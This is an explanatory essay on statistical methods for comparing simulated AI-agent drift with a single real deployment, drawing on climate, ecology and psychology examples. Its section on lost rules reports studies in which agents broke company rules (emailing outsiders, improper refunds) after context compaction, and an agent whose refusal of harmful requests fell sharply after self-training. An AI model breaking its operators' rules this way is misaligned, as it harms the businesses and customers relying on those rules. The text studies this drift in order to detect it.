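Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, turned the procedure around and reported the smallest margin that the data would support at the chosen error level:

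smallest margin = |d| + t × SE

The experiment altered language models' internal computations and asked the models whether anything had changed. It measured how often a model's answer ranked a real alteration above a sham one, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 50%. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the result was about 50.07%, and the smallest margin the data supported was below 0.15 percentage points. In the refund example, the same formula gives 2.7 points when the shops average 11% and 3.2 points when they average 11.5%. A shop that can tolerate a difference of 3 points could rely on the first result, but a shop that can tolerate only 1 point could rely on neither. The formula does not determine how large a difference is acceptable, so researchers who need a verdict still have to set a margin beforehand.

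Ferrara's experiment also shows that a very tight bound can depend on the measure. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial that could be scored, so its result was exactly 50%. But its stated confidence distinguished real alterations from sham ones 64.7% of the time.

*The Organization of Inference* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) compared software agents that planned before starting a task with agents that started immediately. With a limit of 12,000 tokens per task, the planning agents solved 10.0 percentage points fewer of the problems, under the study's more cautious treatment of one missing result. The equivalence margin was also 10 points, so the estimate fell exactly on the margin, the p-value was 0.50, and the test did not establish equivalence. The 95% interval ran from 20.4 points fewer to no difference, so the result was compatible with equal performance and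 with a gap about twice the margin.

When they define the test, Zhang and colleagues don't relate the 10-point margin to a cost or any other outside standard. With a margin that wide, a method could have passed while failing several more tasks in every hundred, which might matter a great deal to a software company. When the limit rose to 24,000 tokens, the planning agents' solve rate was 29.6 points higher than the others', so even a pass at the lower limit would not have shown equivalence at the higher one. Similarly, if two drift curves match over a shop's quiet weeks, they may still differ over its busy ones.

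## When there is only one deployment history, or a few

A company with a single deployed agent may have logged thousands of interactions and still not know how much such agents differ from one another. Climate scientists have the same problem, because they can simulate the atmosphere many times but observe only the real one. One of their disputes centered on a statistical mistake that is just as easy to make with drift curves.

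### Why a long log is still one history

The refund shop's agent answered 5,200 requests using one set of notes. A bad note from week 2 can affect every later week, and another agent in the same shop might never have written it. The log therefore describes this agent in detail but gives very little information about how other agents would have turned out.

Using more probes doesn't solve the problem. At a violation rate of 10%, chance variation in the answers to 1,000 probes has a standard deviation of about 0.95 points, which is already included in the 2-point spread between laboratory runs. Using 10,000 probes would reduce that spread only to about 1.8 points, because most of it comes from real differences between agents.

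Testing more often has a similar limit, because successive readings from one agent overlap in what they measure. Suppose the shop tests its agent every week for 26 weeks and fits a line to the results. Let ρ be the correlation between one week's departure from the line and the next week's. If the correlation fades by the same proportion with each further week (statisticians call this an AR(1) process), the variance of an average of n readings is larger than it would be for independent readings by a factor of about

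1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

Dividing n by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent readings that would be equally informative:

effective sample size = n(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

With ρ = 0.8 the factor is 9, so 26 weekly readings carry about as much information as 3 independent ones. This figure is rough because 26 readings give only an imprecise estimate of ρ. The effective size would be 6.5 if ρ were 0.6 and 1.4 if it were 0.9.

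Even those three readings all come from the same agent. If a bad note stays in its memory permanently, the effect never fades, so a longer record won't average it out.

Resampling the data can conceal the same limitation. In *E2Sim*, Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 days in the lives of ten people who share one world, running their own method and four simpler ones once each. They resampled the ten people to draw 95% bands around the weekly results, so the bands leave out variation between runs, as they state. The ten are not independent either, since an event in their shared world can change what several of them do. In later weeks, exact repeats made up 1 to 3% of actions with the new method and roughly 35 to 60% with most of the others. A gap that wide may well persist in a second run. The difference in consistency scores is much harder to judge, because the new method got 52.1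 out of 100 and one of the simpler methods got 56.5. Gong and colleagues also had no real histories to compare with, so their scores measure coherence within the simulated world.

### The dispute over tropical temperatures

Climate models predict that greenhouse gases warm the tropical troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, more than the surface beneath it. Early satellite and weather balloon records showed less warming in the troposphere than the models predicted. In 2007, David Douglass and three co-authors compared the observed trends with the average trend of a set of climate models and concluded that models and observations disagreed. One of the co-authors, Fred Singer, also claimed that the result disproved human-caused greenhouse warming.

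Santer, Thorne and colleagues (2008), in *Consistency of modelled and observed temperature trends in the tropical troposphere*, repeated the test with 19 models and found the mistake. Between 1979 and 1999 the models' lower troposphere warmed by an average of 0.215°C per decade, with a standard deviation of 0.092 between models. A satellite record from the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) gave 0.060. With m models and a standard deviation s between them, Douglass's test calculates

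d* = (model average − observed trend) / (s/√m)

The denominator is about 0.02, so the UAH trend appeared to be more than seven standard errors from the models.

But s/√m measures only how precisely the researchers know the models' average. The test treats the observed trend as exact, although chance affects it too. El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years, can raise or lower a 21-year trend depending on when it occurs. Santer and colleagues illustrate this with five runs of one Japanese model. The runs had the same physics and greenhouse gases but different starting conditions, and their trends ranged from 0.042 to 0.371°C per decade. The lowest trend is farther from the models' average than the UAH trend is, so Douglass's test would have rejected that run even though it came from a climate model.

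The test also gets worse as researchers add runs. Suppose N series all come from the same process, and one of them plays the part of the observations. The gap between that one and the average of the others has a standard deviation of σ√[N/(N − 1)], where σ is the spread of single series. The test divides the gap by about σ/√(N − 1), which makes the result √N times too variable. If Z is a standard bell-curve variable, the share of false rejections at the 5% level is

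Pr(|Z| > 1.96/√N)

The test rejects a correct model 65% of the time with 19 series and 84% of the time with 100. Santer and colleagues found the same percentages when they tried the test on artificial temperature records. With enough series, it would reject nearly every correct model.

Their correction adds the uncertainty of the observed trend, sₒ, to the denominator:

d₁* = (model average − observed trend) / √(s²/m + sₒ²)

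They estimated sₒ from the record itself. The UAH record has 252 monthly values, but successive months have a correlation of 0.89, so the effective sample size is only about 14.5. That makes sₒ more than four times as large as it would be if the months were independent. The statistic falls from 7.16 to 1.11, which is far from significant. For another satellite record, from the company Remote Sensing Systems (RSS), it falls from 2.25 to 0.37.

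The corrected test was sound but weak. *An updated comparison of model ensemble and observed temperature trends* (McIntyre and McKitrick, 2009) accepted that the observed trend is uncertain. It then pointed out that, with the same uncertainty, none of the satellite trends for 1979 to 1999 differed significantly from zero, so the records were compatible with both the models' average and no warming.

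McIntyre and McKitrick then extended the observations to 2008, assuming that the simulated trends had continued after 1999, when most of the simulations ended. The UAH trends now differed significantly from the models' average in both atmospheric layers tested, while the RSS trends did not. Recalculating a test every year makes it more likely to cross the significance threshold by chance at least once, but one of the UAH results had stayed beyond the threshold in every year since 2003, which is hard to attribute to a single chance result. McIntyre and McKitrick also questioned the AR(1) assumption, because temperatures may stay correlated for longer than it allows.

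Santer and colleagues also ran a more sensitive test. They subtracted the lower troposphere's temperature from the surface temperature, which removed much of the natural variation the two share and raised the effective sample size from about 15 to more than 50. The models' average then differed significantly from the observations in all four comparisons with the UAH data and in none with the RSS data. Two research groups had produced these datasets by correcting the same satellite measurements in different ways, so the test's result depended on the corrections.

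A similar subtraction could help the refund shop. Each week it could run the same probes on its agent and on a copy with an empty memory, and record the difference. Changes that affect both, such as a new version of the judge, would largely cancel out. The difference would still vary from agent to agent, because each agent writes its own notes.

The statistical error did not mean that the models were right. *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tropical troposphere has warmed in both models and observations, but most simulations warm it too much. *Natural variability contributes to model–satellite differences in tropical tropospheric warming* (Po-Chedley, Santer and colleagues, 2021) found that natural variation is large enough to explain the gap even over 40 years. Simpson and colleagues think the gap probably has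 a combination of causes, including natural variation, errors in the satellite records and some models that are too sensitive to greenhouse gases.

### One refund agent against twenty runs

The refund shop's agent finished with a violation rate of 13%, and the twenty laboratory runs averaged 10% with a standard deviation of 2 points. Douglass's test would give

3 / (2/√20) = 6.7

which looks decisive. Treating the deployment as one more run gives

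3 / (2 × √(1 + 1/20)) = 1.5

A gap at least this large would occur by chance about 16% of the time. With 200 laboratory runs, the same figures would give 21 on the faulty test but still 1.5 on the correct one.

With only one deployment, however, the laboratory can't pass the equivalence test. The 90% interval extends about 3.5 points on either side of the observed difference, which is wider than the 3-point margin even if that difference is exactly zero. Unlimited laboratory runs would only narrow it to 3.3 points. More deployments help much more:

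| Deployments | Half-width of the 90% interval | Largest difference that passes | Chance of passing if the averages are identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 points | none | 0% |
| 2 | 2.6 points | 0.4 points | about 23% |
| 3 | 2.1 points | 0.9 points | about 52% |
| 5 | 1.7 points | 1.3 points | about 80% |

All of this assumes that deployments vary as much as laboratory runs do. Santer and colleagues could estimate the uncertainty of the observed trend from the record itself, because El Niño occurred several times within it. If agents differ in ways that last for the whole deployment, the refund shop can't do the same and has to use the laboratory's 2 points instead.

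That assumption can decide the result. If real deployments had a standard deviation of 4 points, because shops differ in their customers, the statistic would be about 0.7. If they had a standard deviation of 1 point, perhaps because staff correct the worst agents, it would be 2.7 and the difference would be significant. Researchers should report the result for several plausible values of the spread. A second deployment helps only a little in estimating the true value, since two readings can be close together by chance.

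### Ranking a whole trajectory

The calculation above uses only the final reading and assumes a bell curve. A rank test can use a whole trajectory and needs no assumption about the shape of the spread. The researchers first choose a score for how unusual a curve is. For example, they could compare each curve with the mean of all the others at every checkpoint, divide each gap by the others' standard deviation, and take the largest result. They calculate this score in the same way for the deployment and for each of the m laboratory runs. The p-value is then

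p = (1 + number of runs at least as unusual as the deployment) / (m + 1)

If the deployment is like one more laboratory run, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With twenty runs, its chance of being the most unusual of the 21 curves is 1/21, or 4.8%, which is the smallest p-value the test can give. With nine runs the smallest is 10%, so a test at the 5% level could never conclude that the deployment differs from the laboratory runs, however unusual it looked. If three of the refund laboratory's twenty runs were at least as unusual as the deployment, p would be 4/21, or 19%.

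The argument requires the curves to be exchangeable, which means swapping the deployment with any of the runs would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Small differences in procedure can break exchangeability. If the shop used 200 probes and the laboratory 1,000, the deployment's readings would be noisier and its curve would tend to look more unusual. The shop took readings only at weeks 13 and 26, so the score for every laboratory run must use only those two points. If staff changed the shop's agent partway through, the runs need the same change. If the researchers had adjusted the laboratory to fit this deployment, the deployment would look more typical than it should.

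### Bands around the laboratory curves

Researchers often plot the simulated curves as a band and check whether the real curve stays inside. The simplest band runs from the lowest to the highest simulated value at each point. With m simulations, a curve from the same process falls outside the band at any given point with probability 2/(m + 1). The probability that it falls outside somewhere along its length is higher, because the check is repeated at many points. *Some recent developments in statistics for spatial point patterns* (2016) credits the statistician Brian Ripley with noticing this in 1977, but people kept treating such bands as tests of the whole curve.

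*Global envelope tests for spatial processes* (Myllymäki, Mrkvička and colleagues, 2013) measures how strongly 337 particles in a cell membrane cluster at different distances and compares the resulting curve with 99 simulations of a simple model. A correct model had a 2% chance of being rejected at any one distance, but about a 36% chance over the whole range of distances.

The refund laboratory has only twenty runs, so a deployment just like them has a 2/21 (9.5%) chance of falling outside the band at each checkpoint. If ten checkpoints were independent, such a deployment would fall outside the band at least once 63% of the time. Readings from one agent are correlated, which lowers this figure by an amount that depends on the agent.

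A whole-curve band, or global envelope, is wide enough that a curve from the same process has at most a 5% chance of leaving it anywhere along its length. Myllymäki and colleagues build one from ranks. At each point, they rank every curve from the top and from the bottom and keep the smaller of its two ranks. A curve's "extreme rank" is the smallest rank it gets across all points, so a curve that is the highest or lowest at one point has an extreme rank of 1. The method rejects the model if too few of the simulated curves are as extreme as the real one. Plotting the band also shows where the real curve left it, which can suggest what is wrong with the simulation.

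Ties are a problem when there are few runs. With three checkpoints, up to six of the 21 refund curves could be the highest or lowest somewhere and share the extreme rank of 1. If the deployment were among them, its p-value could be anywhere from 0 to 29%, and the test would be inconclusive. *Structured space-sphere point processes and K-functions* (2018) cites a recommendation of 2,499 simulations for a test at the 5% level. That is easy for a model of particles, but the refund laboratory would have to process 13 million requests. A refinement in the software package *GET* (2019) breaks most ties by also considering how much of its length a curve spends at its most extreme rank. With only twenty runs, that version or a single score like the one described above is a better choice.

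A simulator for an exercise-coaching app shows how pointwise bands work in practice. Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, and built it to choose between learning algorithms before a 36-week trial. The app decides twice a day whether to suggest some activity, and is meant to improve how people feel about exercise. The simulator is based on data from 28 of the 43 people who completed an earlier 12-week study. Liu and colleagues left out eight people who had too little data and seven whose feelings about exercise were already very positive.

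They simulated 100 trajectories for each person and calculated what percentage of that person's real measurements fell inside the pointwise 95% bands. The average was 92.7% for weekly feelings about exercise, 89.9% for steps in the four hours after each decision, 93.8% for how people expected exercise to feel, and 97.7% for measures of engagement with the app. These figures are close to 95%, but they come from 28 histories, far more than any public record of deployed agents contains.

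Even so, they are weaker evidence than they may appear. Liu and colleagues had fitted the simulator to the same 28 people, so the check does not show how well it would predict anyone else. Pointwise bands also do not test the order of events. If a person's real scores fell over the 12 weeks while the simulated ones tended to rise, every real score could still lie inside a wide band. An average of 93% could mean that nearly everyone had a few scores outside the band, or that the simulator was badly wrong about two or three people. The study also reports checks on how values persist over time, but a whole-curve test for each person would address the order of events more directly.

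### Sharing information between a few deployments

Twelve weeks of data are not much for fitting a separate model of each person. Liu and colleagues therefore used partial pooling for some parts of the simulator, which moves each person's estimates towards the group average. The same method can help with a handful of deployments. If τ is the standard deviation of the shops' true violation rates and s is the error in one shop's reading, the estimate for that shop is

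group mean + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] × (shop's reading − group mean)

Suppose the readings for three shops are 8%, 11% and 14%, and τ is 1.76 points, the refund laboratory's spread after removing the error from the probes. With 1,000 probes per shop, s is 0.95 and each estimate keeps 78% of its reading's distance from the mean, so the estimates are 8.7%, 11% and 13.3%. With 100 probes per shop, s is 3 and the outer estimates move to 10.2% and 11.8%. Giving noisy readings less weight usually makes the estimates more accurate as a group, but it makes an unusual agent look more ordinary than it is.

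Three shops are too few to determine τ. If their readings had a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% interval for τ would run from about 1 to 12.6 points. Researchers have to supply the missing information as a prior, a statement of which values they consider plausible before seeing the data, and with so few deployments the prior can determine the answer.

It is especially risky to use the laboratory's results as the prior for the deployment average. Suppose the researchers believe beforehand that this average lies near the laboratory's 10%, give or take a standard deviation of ω. With n deployments that have a standard deviation of σ, the data receive a weight of

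ω² / (ω² + σ²/n)

and the prior receives the rest. The table shows what follows from the shop's single reading of 13% if σ is 2 points and the laboratory average is known exactly.

| Prior standard deviation, ω | Weight of the deployment | Estimated deployment average | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 20% | 10.6% | 9.1 to 12.1% |
| 3 points | 69% | 12.1% | 9.3 to 14.8% |
| 10 points | 96% | 12.9% | 9.7 to 16.1% |

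With the narrowest prior, the interval lies within 3 points of the laboratory average, so the researchers could declare the two equivalent. But the prior alone gave an interval from 8.4 to 11.6%, so they would have reached the same conclusion without any deployment data. The shop's reading moved the estimate away from the laboratory average.

Reporting the weights, or repeating the analysis with a wider or differently centred prior, shows how much the result depends on the choice of prior. With three shops, the data would have a weight of 43% under the narrowest prior and 87% under the middle one, so the choice would still matter, though less.

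### What one history can refute

A single deployment can disprove a claim that something never happens. If researchers concluded from their runs that an agent with a certain kind of memory can't collapse, one collapse in a shop would prove them wrong. A single deployment can also be evidence against a claim that something is rare. If at most one agent in 100 should collapse, the agent in a shop that the researchers picked in advance has at most a 1% chance of collapsing. This calculation doesn't apply if they heard about the shop because its agent had collapsed, since a 1% rate would produce about ten collapses among a thousand shops.

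One history can also be enough to reject a laboratory whose runs vary little. At the 5% level, the refund laboratory, with its standard deviation of 2 points, would be compatible with any final reading between 5.7 and 14.3%. If the standard deviation were half a point, the range would shrink to between 8.9 and 11.1%, and the shop's 13% would lie well outside it. Agreement with a deployment is therefore stronger evidence for a laboratory whose predictions are more precise.

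Rejection doesn't identify what was wrong, though. Simpson and colleagues list five reasons why a climate model may not match observations, and each has a counterpart here. The laboratory agent may respond differently to the same customers, or the simulated customers may be unlike the real ones. The laboratory runs may have the right average but vary too little. The judge may have misread the shop's records, or the researchers may have compared the two curves on the wrong clock. With only one history from the shop, the researchers can't tell which of these explanations is right.

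## Matching qualitative patterns of drift

One history can still narrow down the explanations if researchers examine several features of it instead of a single curve. Ecologists often work this way because they have patchy records of a complicated system and several theories about how it works. *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) describes a general strategy in which researchers collect several observed patterns, preferably at different levels, such as individual animals and whole populations. They then simulate each theory and discard those that fail to reproduce the patterns. Each pattern may be weak evidence because many theories can reproduce it, but few can reproduce them all.

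### Six patterns in a trout stream

Railsback and Harvey (2002), in *Analysis of Habitat-Selection Rules Using an Individual-Based Model*, used the approach to study how trout choose where to feed. They simulated a stretch of a Californian creek as a grid of cells with different depths, currents and food supplies. Every day, each fish moved to the cell within reach that scored highest on one of three rules. Under the growth rule it looked for the fastest growth that day. Under the survival rule it looked for the lowest risk of death that day from anything except starvation. The third rule, expected maturity, multiplied three forecasts for the next 90 days:

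expected maturity = chance of surviving other dangers × chance of not starving × share of breeding size reached

Railsback and Harvey took six patterns from published studies of real fish and checked which rules reproduced them:

| Pattern in real trout | Growth | Survival | Expected maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest fish holds the best spot, and the next largest takes over when it leaves | Yes | No | Yes |
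| Fish move to the edges of the stream in a flood and return afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Young fish use faster water when a larger species competes with them | Yes | No | Yes |
| Young fish use shallower, faster water when predatory fish are present | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adults use faster water in warmer seasons | No | No | Yes |
| Fish accept more danger when food runs short | No | No | Yes |

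The feeding hierarchy ruled out the survival rule, under which all the fish crowded into the safest cell because sharing it made them no less safe. The flood response didn't rule out any of the rules, since fast water is both dangerous and a poor place to feed. The response to larger competitors also counted against the survival rule, and the response to predators ruled out the growth rule, under which young fish hardly moved. The seasonal pattern and the response to a food shortage each ruled out both the survival and growth rules. When Railsback and Harvey cut the food supply by two thirds, growth fell everywhere but the same cell remained the best for growth, so fish following the growth rule stayed put. Under the expected maturity rule, the four largest of five trout moved to a cell with more food but twice the daily risk of death.

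A precise curve of the water speeds that young trout chose would have been less informative, because it was very similar under the growth and expected-maturity rules in the tests with competitors and predators. Railsback and Harvey think this similarity explains why earlier researchers had successfully predicted trout habitat from growth alone.

One of the six successes is debatable. Real young trout moved to shallower and faster water when predators were present. Simulated trout using the expected maturity rule also moved to shallower water, with average depth falling from 35 to 27 cm, but average water speed rose only from 20.5 to 21 cm per second. Railsback and Harvey offer a reasonable explanation, which is that most of the shallow water in one of the experiments was fast. Still, the rule would have failed a criterion that required a clear rise in speed.

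### When an agent loses a rule

The best-documented pattern in AI agents is a jump in misconduct after compaction, in which software summarises or deletes older text to keep an agent's context short. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company, then a long stretch of ordinary work, and then a request that conflicted with the rule. The experiment tested seven models on nine tasks, repeating each task three times per condition, for 1,323 episodes in total. A program detected violations by checking the agent's final action, for example the address on an email.

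No agent broke the rule while its full text was in the context. After one compaction, agents broke it in 30% of episodes, with rates from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Violations rose most, by 50 percentage points, for company-specific rules such as a refund policy, compared with 6 points for general safety norms such as not deleting a live database.

Chen's evidence that the missing text caused the violations is strong. After compaction, agents broke the rule in 38% of the 315 episodes where it was missing from the context and in none of the 90 where it survived. These totals include episodes in which Chen had planted text meant to distort the summary. In a more direct test, GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in a long uncompacted context, broke it 60% of the time with a summary that omitted the rule, and stopped breaking it when Chen put the rule back.

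How often an agent breaks company-specific rules depends heavily on which model writes the summaries it works from. GLM-5.1 broke them in 7% of episodes with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's. The rate also depends on the agent. With DeepSeek's summaries, it was 33% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93% for DeepSeek itself, so Chen goes too far in concluding that violations follow the summariser and not the agent.

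The jump also depends on the compaction settings. As Chen tightened the limit on summaries from 300 words to 15, the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%. The rate was 0% with a method that always keeps the oldest message and 38% with one that keeps only recent messages. A laboratory that compacts differently from the shop could therefore produce a jump that doesn't occur in the shop, or fail to reproduce one that does.

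Repeated compaction raised violations from 0% to 78% over four rounds. These averages can hide a sudden jump in each run, so researchers should first look for patterns in individual runs.

### Seven drift signatures

A drift signature is a qualitative feature of a trajectory, such as a jump or a plateau. To make signatures testable, researchers need a written rule for detecting each one. The rules below are examples for the refund agent. They assume the researchers test a saved copy of the agent with 1,000 probes after every 260 requests, which gives twenty readings after the start. They also assume the researchers fit a line to each half of the run.

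| Signature | Detection rule | Where it has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Steady decline in conduct | Violations rise in both halves, and neither slope is more than twice the other | Models that Shao and colleagues trained on tasks of the models' own making |
| Plateau | Violations rise at least 3 points in the first half, and the 90% interval for the change in the second half lies within ±3 points | Conversations studied by Dongre and colleagues |
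| Late acceleration | Violations rise in both halves, more than twice as fast in the second | Rath's modelled workflows |
| Jump after an event | Violations rise at least 3 points between tests just before and just after a compaction or model swap, and again with new probes | Chen's compactions; model swaps in AgingBench |
| Recovery after a reset | Restoring the starting notes removes at least three quarters of the rise | Chen's restored rule, a partial reset |
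| Dependence on workload | Runs with a heavier load end at least 3 points higher after the same number of requests | AgingBench histories with more changes to each fact |
| A few runs derail | Up to a quarter of runs end more than 10 points above the median, and the rest stay within 6 points of it | One of Kongsilp's groups of five shopping agents; some Vending-Bench models |

The evidence for these signatures is uneven. The evidence for late acceleration comes from a simulation with much of its behaviour built into its assumptions, and the plateau was observed in very short conversations. Shao and colleagues tested their models every ten training steps but plotted the results as smoothed curves, which can make a sudden drop look gradual. They also tested a coding agent before and after three rounds of learning from its own experience. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4%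 to 54.4%, but two measurements aren't enough to tell whether the fall was gradual or sudden.

An experiment by Zhu and colleagues offers a plausible explanation for the workload result. They varied how often the facts in a history changed. An agent that searched its raw history got worse once a fact had more versions than one search could return, while the performance of an agent that kept its own notebook stayed steady. A laboratory test with a light workload might therefore never reach the point where the deployed agent begins to fail.

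The detection rules can make mistakes. Allowing for chance error in the probes, they would classify a perfectly straight rise in the violation rate at the laboratory's average pace as a steady decline about 97% of the time. Jumps are harder to identify correctly because the software compacts the notes 182 times. If the violation rate were 10% throughout, chance alone would produce about two apparent jumps of 3 points, so the rule requires a second test with new probes.

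A rule also has to specify whether drift is measured by calendar time or by number of requests. The refund agent's record shows late acceleration by calendar time, but measured by requests, its violations rose only 1.5 times as fast in the busy weeks as before, which fits a steady decline in compliance.

### Three mechanisms for the refund agent

Suppose the shop gave the agent its refund policy in an ordinary message on the first day, so the nightly compaction can shorten the policy along with everything else. At least three mechanisms could then explain the rise from 2% to 13%. Compaction may have removed part of the policy. The agent may have learned from customers' reactions that refunds please them. Or its memory may have accumulated so many similar past cases that a search brings up the wrong one.

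The table compares these mechanisms with four signatures and an invented record from the shop. "Either" means the mechanism is compatible with the signature being present or absent.

| Signature | Lost policy text | Learned leniency | Crowded memory | Shop's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations rise faster per week when traffic triples | Either | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Violations jump at a compaction | Yes | Either | No | No |
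| Restoring the first day's notes brings back the starting rate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrongful refusals rise along with improper refunds | Either | No | Yes | No |

The absence of a jump counts against lost policy text, and the flat rate of wrongful refusals counts against a crowded memory. Of the three explanations, only learned leniency fits the whole record. The successful reset doesn't help choose among them, but it counts against explanations outside the agent's notes, such as an unannounced change to the model.

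Some of these predictions depend on details. Traffic is marked "either" under lost policy text because busier days leave more to summarise each night, and Chen found that tighter summaries lose more rules. Learned leniency could cause a jump if one night's summary turned several generous decisions into a general habit. The policy text could also disappear one clause at a time, with each loss adding less than 3 points. The jump rule would not detect these small increases, so the record rules out only the version of lost policy text in which one loss has a large effect.

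The laboratory agent then needs the same four checks. If its wrongful refusals also rise, it is probably drifting for a different reason from the shop's agent, even if their total violation rates match.

### How much four matches are worth

Suppose that a wrong mechanism has a one-in-three chance of producing each pattern, independently of the others. The chance that it produces all four is

(1/3)⁴ = 1/81

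or about 1.2%. This would be fairly strong evidence against that mechanism, but the figure depends on the patterns being independent.

Patterns with a shared cause tend to appear together. If a mechanism has a 1/3 chance of producing one pattern and, having produced it, an 80% chance of producing each further one, the chance of all four is (1/3) × 0.8³, or about 1 in 6. In the trout study, the feeding hierarchy and the response to larger competitors both arise from competition for food, and the same two rules reproduced both. The responses to season and food shortage both depend on the risk of starving, and only the expected maturity rule reproduced either. Because these two pairs overlap and the flood pattern ruled out none of the rules, the six patterns provide about three separate pieces of evidence.

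For the refund agent, finding that drift speeds up late in calendar time and finding that it is faster in busy weeks would be almost the same observation, so counting both would exaggerate the evidence. Patterns of different kinds, such as the direction of errors and the response to a reset, are more likely to be independent.

Trying many mechanisms also raises the chance of a false success. If researchers tested ten wrong mechanisms, each with an independent 1-in-81 chance of passing, at least one would pass about 12% of the time. The one-in-three figure is an assumption. The laboratory can check it by building agents with known causes of drift and counting how often each pattern appears.

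### Vague patterns and patterns chosen late

Critics can object that someone who hopes to find a "gradual decline" can see one in almost any curve. Written rules leave less room for this, particularly if a program applies them. In *Verification & Validation of Agent Based Simulations*, Niazi, Hussain and Kolberg (2017) add observer programs to a simulation to log every breach of conditions that experts set beforehand. In a model of wolves and sheep, for example, one condition is that the wolves must never all die. A similar program could apply the seven detection rules to the laboratory's and the shop's records.

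A precise rule can still describe a pattern that too many mechanisms produce. In *Social Network Analysis and Validation of an Agent-Based Model*, Pine, Klipfel and colleagues (2023) simulated friendships among 20,000 residents of Cincinnati without data on the real network. They proposed checking the model against features common to real social networks, such as short chains of acquaintance between any two people. But earlier research they cite found that a few simple rules of interaction can generate networks with realistic features, so passing such a check is weak evidence that the model's particular rules are right. Similarly, all three refund mechanisms reproduce the pattern "violations rise over time".

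Starting conditions can also produce a pattern that looks like a signature of drift. Pine and colleagues gave simulated residents random friends at the beginning, and the number of friendships then fell steeply because most of these pairs rarely met. A laboratory that fills an agent's memory with artificial notes could see a similar early change that is unrelated to drift in use.

Choosing patterns after seeing the results is another danger, which preregistration can limit. Topping, Dalkvist and Grimm (2012), in *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model*, used patterns to test, adjust and develop an existing model of field voles. That can improve a model, but a pattern used to adjust it can't also test it independently. Railsback and Harvey had adjusted their trout model only to growth and survival rates, so its success in reproducing the six patterns was stronger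 evidence.

### Asking people to spot the simulation

Researchers who use written rules will find only the patterns that someone thought of. They can look for other patterns by showing people pairs of records, one from the shop and one from the laboratory, and asking which is real. The raters must not know the answer, and the order within each pair should be random. With 20 independent pairs, a rater who guessed every time would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time.

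Raters may tell the records apart by something other than drift, such as the writing style of simulated customers. They should therefore see only the agent's actions, with names, dates and prices in the same format. Even then, a rater who notices one habit of the shop's only agent may use it to identify every excerpt, so a hundred judgements about one deployment provide less evidence than a hundred independent ones.

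If raters chose correctly in 52 of 100 independent pairs, their true accuracy could be as high as about 60% (the one-sided 95% limit). They may also have been careless or unfamiliar with refund work. Mixing in some laboratory records with a deliberate flaw would show whether they can detect a difference at all. Raters who succeed should explain how, because their reasons can become new detection rules for later records.

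### Changing one thing at a time

Different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of drift. This objection is the hardest to answer by observation alone, but interventions can distinguish the mechanisms. The refund researchers could give the original policy text to a copy of the week-26 agent and leave its other notes unchanged. If violations fell back to 2%, lost policy text would probably be the cause. If they stayed at 13%, the result would rule out that mechanism, including the version in which clauses disappear one by one.

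Zhu and colleagues use a more general set of interventions to find out where an agent's memory fails. They first measure the share of correct answers with the agent's own memory (A₁). They then replace its search with a perfect one that finds the relevant entries in its existing store (A₂). Finally, they give it the relevant passages from the original conversations (A₃). The differences separate three kinds of error:

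search error = A₂ − A₁

writing error = A₃ − A₂

reasoning error = 1 − A₃

If the refund agent scored 87%, 88% and 97%, search would account for 1 of its 13 points of error, note-writing for 9 and reasoning for 3. This would be evidence against a crowded memory, but lost policy text and learned leniency could both produce bad notes, so restoring the policy would still be necessary to tell them apart. Zhu and colleagues treat such results as a guide to where the failure probably occurred, not as an exact division of causes.

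### What patterns and numerical tests miss

Qualitative patterns largely leave out the size of the drift. If the laboratory agent's error rate rose from 2% to 5% and the shop agent's from 2% to 50%, both agents could still decline steadily, recover after a reset and make errors only in the customer's favour. Every signature would match, but the shop could not have learned from the laboratory results how bad the problem could become. An equivalence test with a 3-point margin would detect the difference, given enough deployments.

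Two trajectories can pass a numerical test even when their drift has different causes. In the earlier example with five shops, the shops averaged 11% and the laboratory 10%, which was close enough to pass. Suppose the laboratory's violations came from a crowded memory and the shops' from learned leniency. Better search software would then reduce violations in the laboratory but have almost no effect in the shops.

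## Tuning the simulation until it fits

A simulation can pass numerical tests and reproduce every pattern because researchers kept adjusting its settings until it did. Adjusting settings to bring a simulation's output closer to observed data is called calibration. Some calibration is unavoidable, since nobody knows beforehand how rude the simulated customers should be or how often the agent should condense its notes. But a deployment curve used to calibrate the simulation can no longer be used to test it.

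### What a good fit leaves out

Psychologists often support a theory by adjusting its free parameters and showing that it then fits the data closely. Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, call this a mistake, because the reader still doesn't know how flexible the theory is (which results it could not have fitted), how firmly the data rule those results out, or how likely other results were. The likelihood of other results matters because a good fit is a weak test of a theory that excludes only results nobody expected.

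Roberts and Pashler found no theory that was supported mainly by good fits and had led to demonstrable progress. Rodgers and Rowe offered six examples. In *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler accepted the three from outside psychology, including Kepler's, as good science. In those cases it was clear which observations would have contradicted the theory.

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, built a simulation that fits its data exactly but does not explain them. The data came from a game in which two players each request 11 to 20 shekels and receive that amount, plus a bonus of 20 for requesting exactly one less than the other player. They told ten simulated players to "always pick" a different number each, then chose the mixture of the ten that best matched the requests of 108 students. The match was exact because ten adjustable weights can reproduce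 any distribution over ten numbers. When the rules changed, the students chose differently, but the mixture's predictions could not change and were less accurate than those of GPT-4o with no special instructions.

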